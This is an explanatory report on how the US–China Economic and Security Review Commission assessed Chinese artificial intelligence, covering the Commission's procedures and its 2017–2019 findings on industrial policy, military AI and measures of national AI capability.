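# How the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission has assessed Chinese AI, 2017 to 2026

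## What the commission is and how it reaches a judgment

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a small body that advises the United States Congress on how trade with China affects American security. It publishes an annual report, normally in November, with findings and recommendations. Since 2017 those reports have covered China's artificial intelligence, at first as one of many industries that Beijing was subsidizing. The report of 18 November 2026 gave the AI supply chain its own chapter. The Commission cannot make rules, ban products or fund programs, so its influence depends on whether legislators and officials act on its proposals.

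Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000, in a defense authorization act. In the ChinaTalk interview *The China Commission's Report*, Mike Kuiken, a commissioner who spent two decades on Senate staff, attributes the timing to the debate in Congress over China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations with China. Congress approved both but wanted someone to monitor Beijing and the executive branch. The new body took over staff and offices from an older commission on the trade deficit.

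The USCC's *Charter* is the statute in which Congress asked for yearly reports on "the national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship." It lists eleven subjects that each report must discuss, ranging from weapons proliferation and currency policy to the safety of imported food. AI is not on the list, so the Commission covers it under related subjects: the movement of advanced technology to China, the adequacy of US export controls, Chinese military modernization, and cyber operations. Its assessments of Chinese AI therefore start from the possible effects on American security, and readers who want a neutral survey of Chinese research will also need other sources.

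The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of the twelve commissioners, according to the USCC's *Fact Sheet*, so each party's leaders fill six seats whichever party controls Congress. Commissioners serve renewable terms of about two years. They need expertise in national security and US–China relations, and they elect their own chair and vice chair. They are not members of Congress, and most have other jobs. For the 2026 report, the chair was Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense whom the Senate Republican leader had reappointed, and the vice chair was Kuiken, a Democratic appointee. Kuiken also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, as the USCC's *Commission Members* page discloses. Anthropic is an American AI developer, and the Commission assesses its Chinese rivals.

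The Commission is separate from the House Select Committee on China, which the House set up in January 2023. The Select Committee consists of sitting representatives, 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, and the majority party runs it. Readers are most likely to confuse the two over November 2026. Two days after the Commission's annual report, the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino, released their own investigation of Chinese AI models under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The full text (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) opens with a foreword by the two chairmen, both Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that they had drawn on hearings, classified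 briefings and agency advisories, and that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had briefed them. These sources overlap a good deal with the Commission's. The difference is that two elected chairmen of one party signed the investigation, while the Commission's report is signed by a panel that the leaders of both parties appointed.

The Commission may request information from the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies, subject to rules that protect secret sources, and its members hold security clearances so they can receive it. It is not an intelligence agency and collects no secrets itself. The statute gives it no power to subpoena anyone.

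### From a theme to a vote

Commissioners decide which subjects go on the agenda. Leland Miller, a commissioner who runs a firm that surveys China's economy, told ChinaTalk that they try to look past current issues to what Congress should be watching next. Staff then find out whether there is enough to study. The USCC's *Vacancy Announcement* (2025) for a technology analyst lists duties that include reading the existing literature and interviewing experts to find topics for research and hearings.

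The Commission next holds a public hearing, chaired jointly by a Republican and a Democratic commissioner. For a hearing on India in early 2026, the USCC notice named Hal Brands and Jonathan Stivers as chairs and invited any interested party to file a written statement. Witnesses submit written testimony, speak briefly and answer questions, and the Commission posts a transcript. It held six hearings with 50 witnesses in 2025, according to the executive summary of USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). None of the six had AI in its title, so commissioners heard about AI that year under other headings, such as manufacturing. Testimony is useful for interpretation, since someone who has followed Chinese laboratories for years can tell commissioners which of many government plans matter. It is much weaker on what happens inside a Chinese company, because the witnesses are usually outsiders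 too and the organizers choose whom to invite.

Staff research fills in a lot of the rest. The Commission asked applicants for the analyst post to have professional Mandarin so that they could work from original documents. Kuiken recalled marking five or ten passages in a first draft to ask where staff had found the information, and being amazed at how much was available in open sources. For AI, these sources vary in usefulness. Official plans show what Beijing wants and budgets show what it is willing to pay for, but neither is evidence that the money produced a capable system. A model that a Chinese company has released is much better evidence because outsiders can test it, though it doesn't show what the company has held back.

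The Commission also pays outside authors for longer studies. In September 2026, for example, it released a China Strategic Risks Institute study of threats to trans-Pacific undersea cables (USCC, *All Announcements*). Staff review such studies before publication. The studies can go deeper than a chapter, but their conclusions are the authors' own, so it is a mistake to attribute them to the Commission.

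The Commission also receives briefings, some of them classified, from US agencies, the military, the intelligence community and foreign officials. These could in principle settle questions that open sources cannot, such as how many restricted chips a Chinese military laboratory has bought. The Commission puts what it learns either in the public report or in a classified annex. Public readers cannot check the classified material or tell how much it influenced a given statement in the public report.

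The Commission's last source is travel, perhaps the most frustrating one for AI. Commissioners went to China in 2026, and Kuiken said in a USCC press release that they had failed to get many of the meetings they sought, including with leading technology companies. Kuiken called that "itself a data point", but it is evidence about access, and the Commission still lacks the companies' own account of what they are building.

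Staff draft the chapters. Miller said they commonly tell a commissioner that the evidence does not support a claim, and the two sides then debate it and staff do more research. This is an insider's account, and the published reports do not show which claims were dropped. The staff has also changed. In late 2025 the Commission was hiring its technology analyst into the economics and trade team. By November 2026 the USCC's *Commission Staff* page listed a separate Technology and Innovation team under Emily Weinstein, who came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The executive director, Mike Castellano, had also worked at the Bureau. People with that background know in detail how export controls work, and may also be more likely than others to see them as the answer to a problem.

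Finally, the commissioners vote on the report, with one vote each. All twelve approved the 2025 report and chose ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important. The report was current to 10 October and went to Congress on 18 November, more than five weeks later, so a statement about the best AI model could be out of date by then.

### Opinion, finding, recommendation

Press coverage of the Commission often fails to distinguish between what a witness told it, what it found, and what it recommends to Congress, although these carry quite different weight. A case from 2025 shows the difference.

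If a witness tells the commissioners that American controls on chip sales to China have failed, that remains the witness's own opinion even when the Commission prints it in a transcript or cites it in a footnote.

A finding is a conclusion in a chapter that the commissioners have approved. In the first chapter of USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), they found that Chinese companies had made "notable progress" in advanced semiconductors and AI despite US and allied export controls. This is a much weaker claim than the witness made, because Chinese companies could have made such progress whether the controls failed or slowed China down a great deal.

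The commissioners went further in their recommendation, asking Congress to consider a law that would merge the main offices for export controls and sanctions into a single "economic statecraft" entity. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, quotes their reason as China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of the rules. One can accept that finding and still reject the merger. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, raised an obvious objection with the two commissioners, asking what a better-organized agency would enforce if the administration has in effect paused new export controls. Miller replied that supporters of controls have to make a better case for them, conceding that the evidence for a finding is not enough by itself to win support for the policy.

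Kuiken and Schriver had already published an article that year calling for stronger export controls at the Commerce Department. Kuiken says that as the hearings went on, he grew frustrated with how long decisions languished in the middle ranks of several departments and concluded that "we didn't go big enough". The recommendation therefore expanded on a view the two commissioners already held. This is not improper, since Congress appoints commissioners for their judgment, but readers should treat a recommendation as a proposal shaped partly by commissioners' existing views rather than as a measurement of China.

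### A hardline reputation and a unanimous vote

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the Commission as known for a "generally hardline stance" that typically leads it to call for relatively aggressive US action. The commissioners stress agreement, and in their 2025 letter to Congress they wrote of "a broad and bipartisan consensus". Schneider, who had been reading the Commission's reports for a decade, found them substantive and measured compared with the usual political debate about China.

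These descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because the research chapters can be careful while the recommendations are aggressive. Unanimity among appointees of both parties is decent evidence that a report isn't partisan, but weaker evidence that it is right, because Congress asked all twelve commissioners to examine the same relationship for its effects on security, and suspicion of China is common in both parties. A text that all twelve must sign may also be vaguer than any of them would have written alone, which could explain phrases like "notable progress".

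### What there is to measure

To call China "ahead" or "behind" in AI, an assessor has to pick something to compare. There are at least six candidates.

- Models. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on numerical parameters, called weights, that its developers set by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run; the Commission often writes "open model". Test scores are the usual evidence.
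- Compute, the computing power available to train and run models. Most of it comes from advanced AI chips, processors fast enough for large models and subject to US export controls, which are rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them. Smuggled chips make any count of China's compute uncertain.
- Data, both the text and images that go into training and the records that factories, vehicles and phones produce. Much of it is private, and sheer quantity is a poor guide to usefulness.
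- Talent. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California counts for China by education and for the United States by employer.
- Adoption, meaning how many people and companies use a country's AI and for what. A download is easy to count, but it may not lead to any real use.
- Military use. The Chinese military speaks of intelligentized warfare, its term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian and military bodies. Doctrine and purchase notices are evidence of intent, and outsiders rarely see how the systems perform.

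The Commission and others use the term "AI stack" for the interdependent layers of chips, data centers, software, models and applications. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) explains the vocabulary in plain English, and Schriver introduced it by calling clear, common language "the foundation for sound policy".

The six measures can easily disagree. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a Commission working group, describes how. US export controls act mainly on what it calls the digital loop, in which advanced chips train frontier models. They do little about a physical loop, in which Chinese factories use AI, gather data from that use and improve their systems with the data. Open-weight models need less compute to deploy well, so the physical loop can continue even when the digital loop is short of chips. If that is right, China could trail on compute for years and still take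 the lead in industrial data. This argument concerns what controls "may not prevent" and is more a forecast than a measured result.

Adoption also complicates the assessment of Chinese AI. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes a range of Chinese developers who favor computationally efficient models that others can adapt, and whose models are widely used around the world. It also expresses doubt that these developers can turn that use into lasting businesses, so they look stronger when judged by their number of users than by their finances. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, criticizes American debates for still concentrating on semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure, and bases its own comparison on a wider definition of the AI stack.

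Which measure should count most depends on what one thinks the competition is for. Compute and frontier models matter most if the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. In 2024, the Commission recommended a national program to achieve AGI. If the goal is industrial strength, adoption and factory data matter at least as much as compute and frontier models. Industrial strength is the aim of industrial policy, in which a government uses state plans, subsidies and market protection to build up chosen industries. The Commission first took up AI as part of China's industrial policy.

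## 2017 and 2018: AI as one target of Chinese industrial policy

The Commission released its *2017 Annual Report* (2017) on 15 November that year. The report covered AI mainly in a chapter on Chinese high technology, in a section called *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology* (2017). The section's title doesn't mention AI, and fewer than three of its roughly thirty pages cover it.

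The year before, staff had studied how Chinese policy affected American makers of aircraft, cars and semiconductors. They now asked much the same questions about newer fields with both civilian and military uses: how much Beijing was spending, which foreign firms it was keeping out, and what American companies stood to lose. These questions largely explain why the Commission reported plenty about subsidies, acquisitions and hiring in AI, but rather little about what Chinese AI systems could do.

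### How Beijing builds an industry

The Commission described Chinese industrial policy as a four-step process. The State Council, China's cabinet, selects industries it considers strategic, then publishes a national plan with targets for each. Ministries and local governments write more detailed plans, then carry them out with money, regulations and purchases.

Money is the most visible tool. By the Commission's figures, 21 cities and five provinces had pledged a combined $6 billion for robotics, and subsidies equaled about a tenth of the revenue of two Chinese robot makers, Siasun and Estun. China's total spending on research and development, public and private, rose from 26.5 percent of the American total in 2005 to 75.1 percent in 2015. Governments in China also favor domestic firms when they buy, and write technical standards that foreign products do not meet.

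China can tighten restrictions on foreign investment as an industry matures. Officials "encouraged" foreign investment in carmaking from 1994 to 2010, "permitted" it from 2011 to 2014, and "restricted" it in 2015. The Commission saw this as a typical pattern in which Beijing invites foreign companies in while it needs their capacity, then protects domestic firms that have learned to compete with them.

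China also used policy tools aimed at foreign talent and companies. The Thousand Talents Program, which Beijing started in 2008, had brought more than 4,000 foreigners to Chinese laboratories, companies and research centers. State funds and policies also supported purchases of foreign companies, and in August 2016 the Chinese firm Midea bought Kuka, a leading German industrial robot company. The Commission also listed industrial espionage among these tools and called it "pervasive".

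The Commission's main example of the whole method was solar power. China's Finance Ministry paid 50 to 60 percent of selected companies' production costs, and by 2016 China was making 71 percent of the world's solar modules. Capacity exceeded demand at home, so Chinese firms dumped subsidized panels abroad. World prices fell by 80 percent between 2008 and 2013, and the Commission counted 86 bankruptcies and closures from 2009 to 2015, largely among American and European competitors. It said the policy had also hurt China, including by wasting capital and weakening incentives to innovate.

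Solar panels, a standard product that factories compete to make cheaply, are a reasonable precedent for robots. In 2016 a Chinese vice minister, Xin Guobin, was already complaining that the robotics industry suffered from low quality, overinvestment and duplication. Solar panels are a weaker precedent for AI, because competition in AI in 2017 was largely over research results and the people who could produce them. The Commission's evidence on Chinese research was mixed. Chinese institutions paid cash bonuses of up to $165,000 for a paper in a leading international journal, and China became the world's second-largest source of academic papers, but in April 2017 a cancer journal retracted 107 papers by Chinese researchers because of faked peer reviews.

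### The targets in Made in China 2025 and the AI plan

In May 2015, the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan for upgrading Chinese manufacturing. Segal (2017), in testimony to the House that December, described it as borrowing from Germany's "Industry 4.0", a program for putting sensors and automation into factories. The Chinese plan gives extra support to ten sectors: new energy vehicles, next-generation information technology, biotechnology, new materials, aerospace, ocean engineering and high-tech ships, railways, robotics, power equipment and agricultural machinery. AI is not one of the ten, but the plan covers products that depend on it, such as robots and partly autonomous cars. A companion plan called Internet Plus supports mobile internet, cloud computing, big data and connected devices.

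Most of the numbers that alarmed Washington come from an October 2015 roadmap by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a think tank under the State Council. They are localization targets, the share of the Chinese market that Chinese products should hold by a given year. The targets for supercomputers were 60 percent by 2020 and 80 percent by 2025. The targets for industrial robots were 50 and 70 percent by the same years, compared with an actual share of 31 percent in 2016. By 2025, Chinese brands were also supposed to hold over 60 percent of the market for smart manufacturing products and over half of the market for driver-assisted and partly autonomous vehicles.

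The Commission concluded that reaching the AI-related targets "would close China's growing market" to American and other foreign firms. The figures do not quite support this, since a Chinese share of just over 60 percent would leave foreign firms nearly 40 percent. The plans' stated aim of gradually replacing foreign technology at home and then competing with it abroad does support the Commission's conclusion.

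The Commission also added up the government funds that Beijing had announced since 2014 for these sectors and reached $250.7 billion. The largest by far was a $107.5 billion fund for integrated circuits, about 43 percent of the total. None of the eight items was specifically for AI. The total covers announced funding, including $22.4 billion in credit lines, and does not show how much firms received.

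On 20 July 2017, the State Council released a national plan for AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the Commission wrote "Next-Generation"). According to the Commission's summary, the plan called for Chinese AI technology and applications to match international developments by 2020. By 2030, China was to be at the forefront of both and have a domestic AI market worth RMB 1 trillion ($147.7 billion). For comparison, the Commission cited a bank's forecast that the world market for AI-based systems would reach about $153 billion in 2020.

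American readers differed slightly over what the 2030 goal meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) called it a plan "to capture the lead", which is more ambitious than being at the forefront. Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, grouped the AI plan with Made in China 2025 and took both as evidence that Xi Jinping and other leaders thought AI would decide future military and economic power. Allen also warned that American commentary on China's AI efforts was often far from accurate.

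In its 2017 report, the Commission treated China's AI plan as one more industrial plan and described it alongside existing government support. China's five-year plan at the time called for commercial use of AI in every sector. In February 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission, Beijing's planning agency, had approved a national deep-learning laboratory under the search company Baidu, with an undisclosed amount of funding. Local governments had pledged more than $7 billion for AI. The Commission compared this with the $1.1 billion that the US federal government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure is a total of pledges with no stated period, while the US figure covers one year of research spending and excludes classified work.

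### Who was ahead in 2017

Staff drew much of their material on the other fields from the *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech*, held on 16 March 2017. They used testimony on computing from Addison Snell, chief executive of the consulting firm Intersect360 Research; Mark Brinda, a partner at Bain and Company; and John Costello, an analyst at the risk intelligence firm Flashpoint. Henrik Christensen of the University of California, San Diego, spoke on robotics, and Patrick Sinko of Rutgers University spoke on nanotechnology. The biotechnology witnesses were Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Benjamin Shobert of Rubicon Strategy Group, and Edward You, a supervisory special agent at the FBI.

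The Commission used their testimony, along with its other usual sources, to judge nine fields. It said it had considered the number of firms, market share, research funding, patent applications, articles and citations, but did not say how it weighted them. The right-hand column below gives some of the evidence in the text.

| Field | Verdict | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | US leads | US researchers wrote nearly 37 percent of articles in high-ranking journals in 2015, Chinese researchers 1.4 percent |
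| Nanotechnology | US leads | 22,067 US articles in the 20 leading journals from 2003 to 2013, 3,421 Chinese |
| Cloud computing | US leads | US firms held at least four of the top five places in each market in 2016 |
| Collaborative robots | US leads | A US technological lead in robots that work alongside people |
| Artificial intelligence | Close competition | The US had more patent applications, firms and funding; Baidu was strong in speech |
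| Quantum information science | Close competition | 918 US patent applications to China's 522 in 2015; China led in quantum communication |
| High-performance computing | Close competition | 168 US machines in the world's top 500 to China's 160; China had the two fastest |
| Exascale computing | China leads | China was aiming for a working machine by 2020, the US by 2021 |
| Commercial drones | China leads | The Chinese firm DJI held around 70 percent of the world market in 2015 |

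The nine verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. DJI's share was measured in an existing market. China's "lead" in exascale computing was based on its plan to have a machine one year before the United States, since nobody had yet built an exascale computer, which can make a quintillion calculations a second.

The Commission's key finding on AI was that China, "led by Baidu", was "now on par with the United States". But in the Commission's comparison a few pages later, the United States still led in AI patent applications, number of AI firms and funding, with China "quickly closing this gap". These were the only measures the Commission compared directly, and all three were among the criteria it had named for judging leadership. If China was still behind on all three, "on par" was premature.

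The Commission's evidence for parity between Chinese and American AI was mostly about speech. Baidu was becoming the market leader in recognizing and synthesizing English and Mandarin speech, and in March 2017 its DeepVoice system turned text into nearly human speech more than 400 times faster than DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could. This was a real technical result in a narrow area. The Commission also quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive who by then ran the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, and whose assessment is hard to reconcile with parity. Lee thought American firms were about two years ahead in driverless cars, and that the most advanced research was still being done in the United States while Chinese researchers dominated the middle level.

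The sourcing may be part of the explanation. Staff drew the AI passage from newspapers, magazines (including a *Wired* article on how Baidu would win China's AI race), company announcements and government papers, not from the March witnesses. The witnesses could not have assessed the AI plan, because the Commission sent the hearing record, *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017), to Congress on 12 April, three months before Beijing released the plan.

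There was a similar discrepancy in quantum science, even though the Commission had heard from an expert. The Commission found that China had "closed the technological gap", whereas Costello had testified that the United States remained at the forefront, although its lead had "slipped considerably". Later measurements are needed to determine whether the finding of parity in AI was wrong or only early.

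The passage is more solid on how Chinese companies used American research. The Commission described four routes:

- They opened laboratories in the United States. Baidu had two in Silicon Valley, the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing had one, and Tencent had announced one in Seattle.
- They invested in at least 51 American AI companies between 2010 and 2016. One was Neurala, whose technology the US Air Force and NASA had used.
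- They formed partnerships, such as Baidu's with the chipmaker Nvidia on autonomous driving and Huawei's with the University of California, Berkeley, on basic research.
- They hired people. Baidu had recruited Andrew Ng from Google and Stanford and Qi Lu from Microsoft.

Each of these can be checked, and together they support the claim that Chinese AI depended heavily on the American research community. The Commission acknowledged that these ties also created jobs, funded startups and contributed to research in the United States. The evidence doesn't show how much of Baidu's progress came from Beijing's support, since a private company has its own reasons to open a laboratory near Stanford. Baidu could also lose this advantage when researchers left, as Ng had done months before the report appeared.

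### The military account

On 23 February, three weeks before the March hearing, the Commission held its *Hearing on China's Advanced Weapons* (2017). The earlier panels covered hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, and their witnesses included James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Erickson of the Naval War College. The last panel covered AI along with anti-satellite and unmanned weapons. Its three speakers were Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kevin Pollpeter of the research organization CNA, and Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group.

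*Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania, 2017) drew on Chinese military newspapers, journals, patents and purchase notices. Its main point was that officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected AI to change warfare as thoroughly as computer networks had. They called the present stage "informatized" warfare and the coming one "intelligentized". Their interest in AI came partly from studying Pentagon programs closely and worrying about a technological surprise attack from the United States.

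In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google program, beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go. The PLA's Joint Staff Department cited the result as proof of what AI could do for operational command. Kania reported that some Chinese military writers foresaw what they called a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat would move too fast for human commanders to keep up.

On what the PLA already had, she offered three main lines of evidence, and they differ in strength.

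Drone swarms were the best-documented military use of AI. In November 2016 a state-owned defense company and Tsinghua University revealed a formation of nearly 70 small drones that flew autonomously, and in February 2017 a display in Guangzhou used 1,000. Kania thought such swarms could eventually overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defenses, but flying in a display doesn't show how they would cope with jamming.

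Kania had little evidence on missiles beyond a statement by an engineer at a state missile company that future cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI. She wrote that it was "infeasible to verify these claims", though she found some initial progress plausible.

The third was a command system that a team at the National University of Defense Technology had finished by December 2015. The PLA had reportedly issued it to units, and state media praised it as an "external brain" for commanders. Kania found no detailed account of what its AI did.

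She judged that China had the capability to keep pace with the United States in AI "or perhaps even overtake" it, but she kept this judgment about potential separate from any claim about what the PLA had fielded. She also noted that Chinese researchers now seemed to publish more on AI than Americans, though the quality was difficult to compare. Unlike the economic witnesses, she mentioned that the science ministry had reportedly asked a team of experts to draft a national AI plan running to 2030. The State Council published such a plan five months after she testified.

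### Where the two accounts met

The economic and military witnesses described many of the same facts. Kania's testimony and the Commission's account of industrial policy both cover Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory and its partnership with Nvidia. The economic staff saw the partnership as a way for a Chinese company to gain technology. Kania added that a platform for self-driving cars might also serve military ground vehicles. She gave the example of Li Deyi, who worked on self-driving cars and headed the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence while serving as a major general in the PLA.

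The Commission's November report still treated the subjects mostly separately, with advanced weapons in their own section. It connected them in a few paragraphs on military-civil fusion, which it developed into a full argument in 2019. In January 2017, Beijing had set up a central body under Xi to deepen cooperation between civilian and military institutions. The Commission warned that what American firms shared with commercial partners "could be transferred to China's military". Citing Kania, it said this would be hard to stop because private companies were producing the breakthroughs and the same work had commercial and military uses.

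The Commission said that a shared algorithm or a startup's software could reach the PLA, but its AI passage gave no case in which one had. Kania said only that civilian advances were "not unlikely" to reach military use eventually. For supercomputers, the Commission had a documented case. In 2015 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for components going to the National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centers, because the university had used American parts in machines that simulated nuclear explosions.

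The supercomputer case also gave the Commission an early look at how China could limit the effect of export controls by making its own processors, a problem that would dominate the Commission's later work on chips. The license rule stopped China from upgrading Tianhe-2, then the world's second-fastest machine. But the fastest, Sunway TaihuLight, ran entirely on processors that China had designed and made. Snell told the commissioners that the United States was losing its ability to use export controls to restrain other countries, partly because China was steadily funding its own technology.

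### Two modest recommendations

The Commission made two recommendations to Congress in its technology section, and neither mentions AI by name.

- Congress should direct the National Science and Technology Council, a White House coordinating body, to find where the United States was falling behind China in funding, trained workers and coordination between agencies. The council should then write a strategic plan for competing in advanced technology and update it every two years.
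- Congress should direct the FBI, with the Commerce Department, to warn universities, companies, venture investors and startups in dual-use fields about the risks of Chinese partners and investors, including recruitment through Thousand Talents and Project 111, a similar program for foreign experts.

The first follows fairly directly from the March hearing, where Costello had blamed American losses in quantum science on unsteady funding and poor coordination. The second addresses the four routes by which Chinese companies reached American research, but it offers advice to the Americans involved and places no new restrictions on them. Kania had gone further in February, when she called for more intelligence work on the PLA's use of AI, continued research funding, extra scrutiny of Chinese investments and partnerships, and defenses against drone swarms.

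### 2018: connected devices and a study of weapons

In 2018 the Commission devoted its technology chapter and a hearing to next-generation connectivity, which covers 5G mobile networks and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that collect and share data online). Data connects this subject to AI, and the Commission had laid out most of the reasoning in 2017. That year it noted that 5G would be critical for autonomous vehicles and complained that access to data was one-sided. Chinese rules required firms to keep "important data" inside China and made foreign companies manage their data centers there through joint ventures, while Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business could open centers freely in the United States.

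The sharpest version of this argument had been about genetics. You, the FBI agent, told the March 2017 hearing that whoever had the largest and most diverse data sets "wins the day". China's Ministry of Public Security claimed to have more than 40 million people in its DNA database, which it had built partly through forced collection, while the American law enforcement database had just over 13 million. Chinese sequencing companies were also gaining access to American genetic data through acquisitions, accreditation and contracts. The remark was about matching genes to diseases, where data from a wider range of people clearly helps. This does not show that the same is true of data from phones, cars and household devices, much of which may be of little use for training any particular AI system.

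The Commission hired the defense publisher Jane's by IHS Markit to study the military side, and released the resulting report, *China's Advanced Weapons Systems*, on 10 May 2018. The report covers five categories of weapons and, as a separate subject, AI for national defense, and includes its own recommendations. Its topics are largely those of the February 2017 hearing.

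## 2019: military-civil fusion and the first full AI chapter

AI was the first topic at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* on 7 June 2019. In 2017 it had shared the last panel of a weapons hearing. Three of the nine witnesses in 2019 testified on AI, and the other six on new materials, batteries, renewable energy and nuclear power.

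Commissioners Thea Lee and Robin Cleveland chaired the hearing, which covered AI, graphene and batteries. In her opening remarks, Lee called Beijing's drive for a decisive advantage in these technologies a significant threat. Cleveland, the vice chair, linked the three subjects through military-civil fusion. She warned that American universities and companies were in danger of becoming "unwitting partners" in it, because China's military could freely use the results of supposedly civilian research. The Commission had given this argument a few paragraphs in 2017, and it was now the reason for discussing the three subjects together.

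None of the AI witnesses doubted that Beijing wanted all this. They were much less sure how far it had got.

### Ding's comparison of American and Chinese capability

Jeffrey Ding was a doctoral researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. He told the commissioners that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, and that people who thought so were often vague about what they were measuring. Ding called this the "AI abstraction problem", since "AI" could mean anything from a branch of mathematics to a swarm of drones. As an example, he cited a House subcommittee that had warned in 2018 that China's growing investment in AI put American leadership at risk. The only evidence the subcommittee gave was China's total spending on research and development.

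Ding's remedy was to divide "national AI capability" in three ways and look for figures under each. He separated research inputs (money and people) from outputs (papers and patents). He followed the value chain from the software tools that developers everywhere build on, through core technologies, to finished products. Finally, he divided AI by task, since a country can be excellent at facial recognition but mediocre at autonomous driving. He took most of the figures from other people's studies.

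| What Ding compared | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications that inventors went on to file in other countries | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, relative to the world average | 15% fewer | 83% more |
| Companies among the top 20 research spenders in software and computer services, 2018 | 3 | 12 |
| AI practitioners, by Tencent's count | 39,200 | 78,700 |
| Share of the world's AI experts, by Element AI's count | 2% | 41% |
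| Share of world funding for AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| Share of open-source AI software whose main developers are based there | 13% | 66% |
| Facial recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | under 150 |
| Military patents with "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract, 2003 to 2015 | under 100 | over 700 |

China led in the number of AI papers and patents, but these counts were poor evidence of a lead in research. Its researchers had published more AI papers than Americans since 2006, and its patent office had received the most first filings on AI since 2014. Ding then looked for signs of quality. Inventors often patent an invention in several countries if they expect it to make money, but few applicants in China did so. One econometric study had found that Chinese subsidies inflated patent counts by more than 20 percent. China's patent office ranked fifth in highly cited patents, and Chinese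 papers were cited less than the world average.

How China's AI talent compares with that of the United States depends almost entirely on who is counted. Ding distinguished practitioners, who can apply existing AI packages to a problem, from experts, who can lead a project from start to finish and advance the research. Tencent, using a broad definition, counted half as many people in China as in the United States. Researchers at Tsinghua University, also using a broad definition, put China's pool at about 65 percent of the American one. Element AI, using a narrow definition, put it at about 5 percent.

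The comparison across the value chain was also mixed. Chinese startups attracted more money than American ones in 2017, and more than half of all the AI companies ever founded in China started between 2014 and 2016. But many of them relied on underlying American technology. The figures on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, came from a Chinese government white paper. Its contributors, who included Baidu, Huawei and Peking University, called such software an area that "must be fought for".

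Some of Ding's indicators are weaker than this. To show that American companies outspend Chinese ones on AI research, he counted the biggest spenders in software and computer services by total research budget. This is a narrower version of the mistake he had found in the House subcommittee's paper, because companies like Alphabet also spend heavily on things other than AI. His evidence of a Chinese lead in facial recognition is a raw patent count, the measure he had just discounted. The subsidies he cited are too small to explain a sixfold gap by themselves, but the quality of those 900 patents is unknown.

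The military figure is the most doubtful, though it is decent evidence of who had a head start. It came from an unpublished dissertation by Jon Schmid at Georgia State University, and Ding conceded that armed forces do not patent many of their most important systems. He argued that manufacturers do patent the components, which may be right. But an unmanned vehicle can run without much AI, and the data end in 2015, before most of the Chinese military projects that worried the Commission.

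Ding did not combine the results into a score. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it leaves readers without a rule for what to conclude when one country leads in startup funding and the other in software tools. The comparison contains no figure for chips or computing power. At the foundation of the value chain, Ding measured only software, where the American lead was already clear. He measured data only indirectly, through the tasks that depend on it. Nearly every entry is a snapshot, so the comparison shows little about how fast the gaps were closing.

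Commissioner Roy Kamphausen, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the emphasis on quality was special pleading on behalf of the West, and how Chinese scholars would respond. The written testimony contained part of an answer, since several of the figures least flattering to China came from Tencent, Tsinghua and the Chinese government. However, those institutions may have emphasized weaknesses to attract more funding.

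### Ability now and ambition later

Elsa Kania, who had testified on military AI in 2017, testified again, now with posts at the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She described the PLA as moving quickly on AI and hoping to surpass the American military. Commissioner James Talent asked whether she and Ding disagreed.

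Both said not necessarily. Kania explained that military research is opaque and shows up poorly in patents and papers. She accepted that China had major limitations in core technologies for the near term. Much of what she could document was "the activity and the momentum" of new projects, and she said it was hard to know what results they would bring. She added that China's education ministry was expanding AI teaching on a huge scale, which might give the country a major advantage in talent in ten or twenty years.

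Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI. She reconciled Ding's and Kania's accounts by distinguishing what China could do, which Ding had studied, from what it hoped to do, which Kania had studied. Toner said that, by the available indicators, China had not yet had significant success.

Kania did not fully accept the second half of that claim. She pointed to China's hypersonic weapons and to the PLA's use of machine learning on images from satellites and other sensors. The machine learning work is relevant, but the hypersonic weapons show only that China's defense industry can build a weapon it set out to build, and AI may be harder to plan for than a missile.

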